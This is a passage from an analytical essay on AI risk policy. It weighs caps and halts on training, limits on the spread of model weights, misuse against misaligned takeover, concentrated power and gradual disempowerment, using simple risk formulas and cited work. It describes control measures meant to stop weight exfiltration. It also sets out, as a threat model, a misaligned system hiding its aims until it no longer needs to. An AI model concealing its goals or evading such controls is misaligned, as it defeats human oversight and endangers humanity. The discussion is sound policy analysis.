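If the cap is at or above the danger level, the halt came too late. Every actor at or above the cap has a system that could disempower humanity, so the distinction between the two groups no longer matters. A rule about training would not address the main danger, which would come from systems already in use. Governments would then need controls on use, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lacks them.

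Plan A would deliberately come close to this situation by pausing at about the level of the most gifted humans. Astral Codex Ten explains that the pause's safety would depend mainly on control, which means confining systems that might not be trustworthy. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and testers would constantly attack the defences.

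Companies could perhaps do all this at a few dozen audited sites, but thousands of small offices could not. Even with guarded sites, the risk grows with their number. If each had a 1% chance of losing control of its systems over ten years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% with five sites and 40% with fifty. Plan A can therefore let many companies reach the frontier and everyone in the world use their systems, but it cannot let everyone keep a copy.

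Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, and steady progress may give little warning that a model is about to reach it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a model's measured performance can improve steadily while a new ability appears abruptly, as happened when language models learned to add three-digit numbers.

A finished model may also be able to do more than its developer has discovered. Holders can give it tools, train it further or let it work for longer, so having more of them means more attempts to draw out a hidden ability. Let d be the chance that a model at the cap has a hidden ability that could lead to a takeover, and e the chance that any one holder brings it out in a given year. The chance that somebody does so that year is

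d × [1 − (1 − e)^N].

If we assume that d is 5% and e is 1 in 1,000, the result is 0.05% with ten holders, 3.2% with a thousand and 5% with ten thousand. Beyond that, more holders make almost no difference, because somebody would have found the ability anyway. Limits on spread are therefore most valuable while there are few holders.

Some of the people who found such an ability would be safety researchers, and an early warning from one of them could prevent a catastrophe. The developer of a closed model could then withdraw it, but if the weights were public, every other holder would learn from the warning what to look for.

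An actor above the cap takes a different risk, because each increase in capability might cross the danger level. If that level lies somewhere between the cap and a million times the cap's effective compute, and each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to cross it, then a project that reaches ten times the cap has a 1 in 6 chance of having crossed it. A project that reaches a hundred times the cap has a 1 in 3 chance. Crossing the danger level makes a takeover possible but not certain.

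### Catastrophes with and without a recovery

Two catastrophes can be equally likely in a given year but leave very different chances of recovery. After a severe cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, the survivors could rebuild, find out what happened and restrict the systems responsible. Nobody could do that after human extinction or a permanent AI takeover.

Scher and colleagues base their case for a halt on the difference between harms humanity would probably survive and extinction. They expect increasingly capable AI tools to bring mass unemployment, war, oppressive surveillance, large-scale hacking and perhaps new biological weapons, and they write that humanity "can probably survive" these. They think misaligned superintelligence, a system with goals that conflict with human interests, would plausibly kill everyone. It might do so deliberately, to prevent people from building a rival,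 or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not require people to survive.

A few actors above the cap can easily be the greater danger even if they cause catastrophes less often. Suppose the 10,000 holders in the table, who cause an average of one catastrophe every ten years, kill ten million people each time. That averages one million deaths a year. If the three actors above the cap are also above the danger level, and a catastrophe they cause kills all eight billion people, the average is about 240 million deaths a year, without counting the generations who would never be born. The expected deaths from these three actors are over 200 times as high, even though they cause catastrophes less than a third as often.

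On these assumptions, a few actors above the danger level are a much greater danger than many actors at the cap. This doesn't hold for a few actors above the cap but below the danger level, because there would be only three of them, though they might be more capable of misuse than anyone at the cap.

Trial and error also works better against misuse than against misalignment. If criminals shut down one hospital, other hospitals can learn from the attack. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that trial and error would fail with very capable systems. A misaligned system that understood its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so its developers might see no warning to learn from.

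How likely such a system is to cause a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. None of these figures is a yearly chance for one developer, so none can be used directly as q. But if building the first superintelligence carried a 10% chance of extinction, that one act would be about as likely to cause a catastrophe as a thousand holders would be over ten years, if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, and the result would be far worse.

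The weak point in this argument is that the harm from misuse is only probably reversible. A severe enough engineered epidemic might kill so many people that civilisation never recovered. Some misuse would then be as irreversible as takeover, and the number of people able to build such a weapon would matter as much as the number of projects above the cap.

### The case for dealing with misuse first

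There is better evidence for the danger of misuse than for the danger of an AI takeover. Models have already completed simulated attacks on company networks, and criminals could use such models for real attacks without any new invention, whereas no system has yet come close to disempowering humanity.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) turns this into a quantitative argument. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes an intelligence from the tools it uses to affect the world, such as weapons, laboratories and computer networks. A superintelligence with no tools would be harmless, while Stalin killed a million people in two years with ordinary intelligence and a large police force. Sotos expects that, before a superintelligence appears, malicious people with specialised software will be able to misuse any existing tool.

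He calculates how long civilisation would last if N people could end it and each had a yearly chance P of doing so. The median is

ln(0.5) / [N × ln(1 − P)] years.

With 3,000 capable biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year, the median wait is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist would shorten it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median wait falls to 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

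Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 biologists. He thinks a world with that many capable people is both nearer and more likely than such a superintelligence. He adds that human misuse limits how much risk a superintelligence could contribute. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point.

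When fewer people are capable, his formula supports the opposite conclusion, that one very dangerous actor can add more risk than thousands of ordinary ones. Adding the murderous superintelligence to the world with 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos gives a similar example with people. If each of the world's 2,755 billionaire individuals and families had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% yearly chance, it would be 4.2 years.

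The superintelligence matters less only if the number of capable people is already huge. Sotos suggests it could be about 180,000, the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be 3.8 years, and adding the murderous superintelligence would reduce that only to 3.0. But if 180,000 people had each posed that risk, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026. Its survival is some evidence that far fewer people have the ability or that they are less likely to use it.

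Sotos also groups the collapse of civilisation with extinction, although survivors might recover from a collapse. His argument would be weaker if it gave extinction more weight than collapse.

This view assumes that the danger level is far off, or that people will acquire the means to end civilisation long before any AI system can do it alone. It supports limits on spread, especially for specialised biological software and the materials that attackers need, but gives little reason for a halt on general AI. The two policies are compatible, however. Sotos wants societies to secure their most dangerous tools against any user, human or machine. A superintelligence might need large quantities of a virus or some other physical item that takes time to make, which would give people a chance to stop it. But a system far more capable than people might find tools that nobody had thought to secure.

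Kokotajlo ranks the problems in almost the opposite order. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, he puts loss of control first among five concerns and misuse by weak actors last. He considers most misuse manageable, with biological weapons as the main exception.

### Unchecked power above the cap

Obedient systems could also make a few actors above the cap dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with perhaps one to ten people, who could gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge. Kokotajlo ranks this concentration of power second among his concerns, just behind loss of control.

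Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which threaten foreign enemies but are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator. Superintelligence would be useful in domestic politics as well. A company with millions of expert-level systems might influence elections, and the public might not know what values the company had trained into them. He wants others to catch up because he objects to a world with "just a few giant armies of supergeniuses controlled by a few CEOs".

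The number of actors at the frontier affects how dangerous each one is. A company with a system far better than everyone else's might overpower them, but if thirty companies in ten countries have similar systems, none can easily dominate the rest. Raising N in the formula would therefore lower q, an effect the simple comparison leaves out.

This view assumes that people can control very capable systems, because a company that cannot control its superintelligence does not gain power from it. It also implies that serious danger could begin at a lower level of capability than an AI takeover would require. An AI acting alone would have to be more capable to seize power than one helping a government that already has an army, money and loyal officials. The danger depends on how far ahead the government is of everyone else, as well as on how capable its systems are.

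The fear of concentrated power supports a halt, since a halt that worked would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, but the same fear counts against strict limits on spread. If only a few licensed companies could have systems at the cap, the halt would protect them from new competitors for as long as it lasted. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if others caught up, early leaders might stay dominant because they had used their first profits to grow and had built AI into products that customers found hard to leave.

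Open weights would weaken these companies more than almost any other policy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, values open-weight models because they prevent power from concentrating, but says they require strong defences against misuse.

Plan A would keep the weights of frontier models private, but one of its authors told a critic that the plan would still work reasonably well if open weights were legal. Another objection is that the governments in charge could keep the monitoring system and drop the rules that protect the public. The plan's defenders answer that several governments, some of them democratic, would be less dangerous than a single ruler. That seems right, but it does not show that the governments would keep to the plan. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, and considers the alternatives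 worse.

MIRI's draft raises a similar problem, because it would centralise AI hardware and give governments new surveillance powers. Scher and colleagues propose to limit abuse by defining those powers narrowly, making their use transparent and requiring several countries to share control. They think the draft would still carry less risk of authoritarian rule than letting a private company build superintelligence with little public oversight. This is plausible if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance powers would be the more immediate threat.

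### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their profits to weaken labor protections.

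The formula does not apply to this kind of catastrophe, because no single actor causes it. Each company could act lawfully and gain from replacing its staff, while the combined effect left most people without influence. No single system would have to reach the danger level either. The risk depends on how much human work AI can do cheaply and how widely people use it to do that work.

Plan A's own scenario shows how this could happen with both a pause and widespread capability. By 2036 or 2037, AI has stopped at the level of top human experts and companies in many countries have it, but only 8% of Americans still have jobs. State payments make everyone else rich by today's standards. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be more than met and the social effects to be much harder to predict. He also counts job loss among his five concerns because governments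 might care less about citizens whose work they no longer need. The public would then have little power to demand the payments it depended on.

A halt could prevent much of this if it began before AI could replace most workers, but a pause at expert level would come too late. Even an immediate halt would leave many jobs exposed if Kokotajlo is right that today's systems alone would change society over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did.

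It is hard to tell whether limiting the spread of AI would reduce gradual disempowerment. With many companies at the cap, one that kept its human staff could lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI. With only a few companies, competition would be weaker, but their owners would gain much of the influence that workers lost. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to halt early, but only a weak reason to favour either many actors or few. Governments would also need rules about how people use AI, and ways for citizens to keep political power without jobs.

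A slow loss of influence should be easier to reverse than a sudden takeover, because voters and workers could see it happening and respond. But reversing it would get harder every year, because the people who wanted to do so would have less power.
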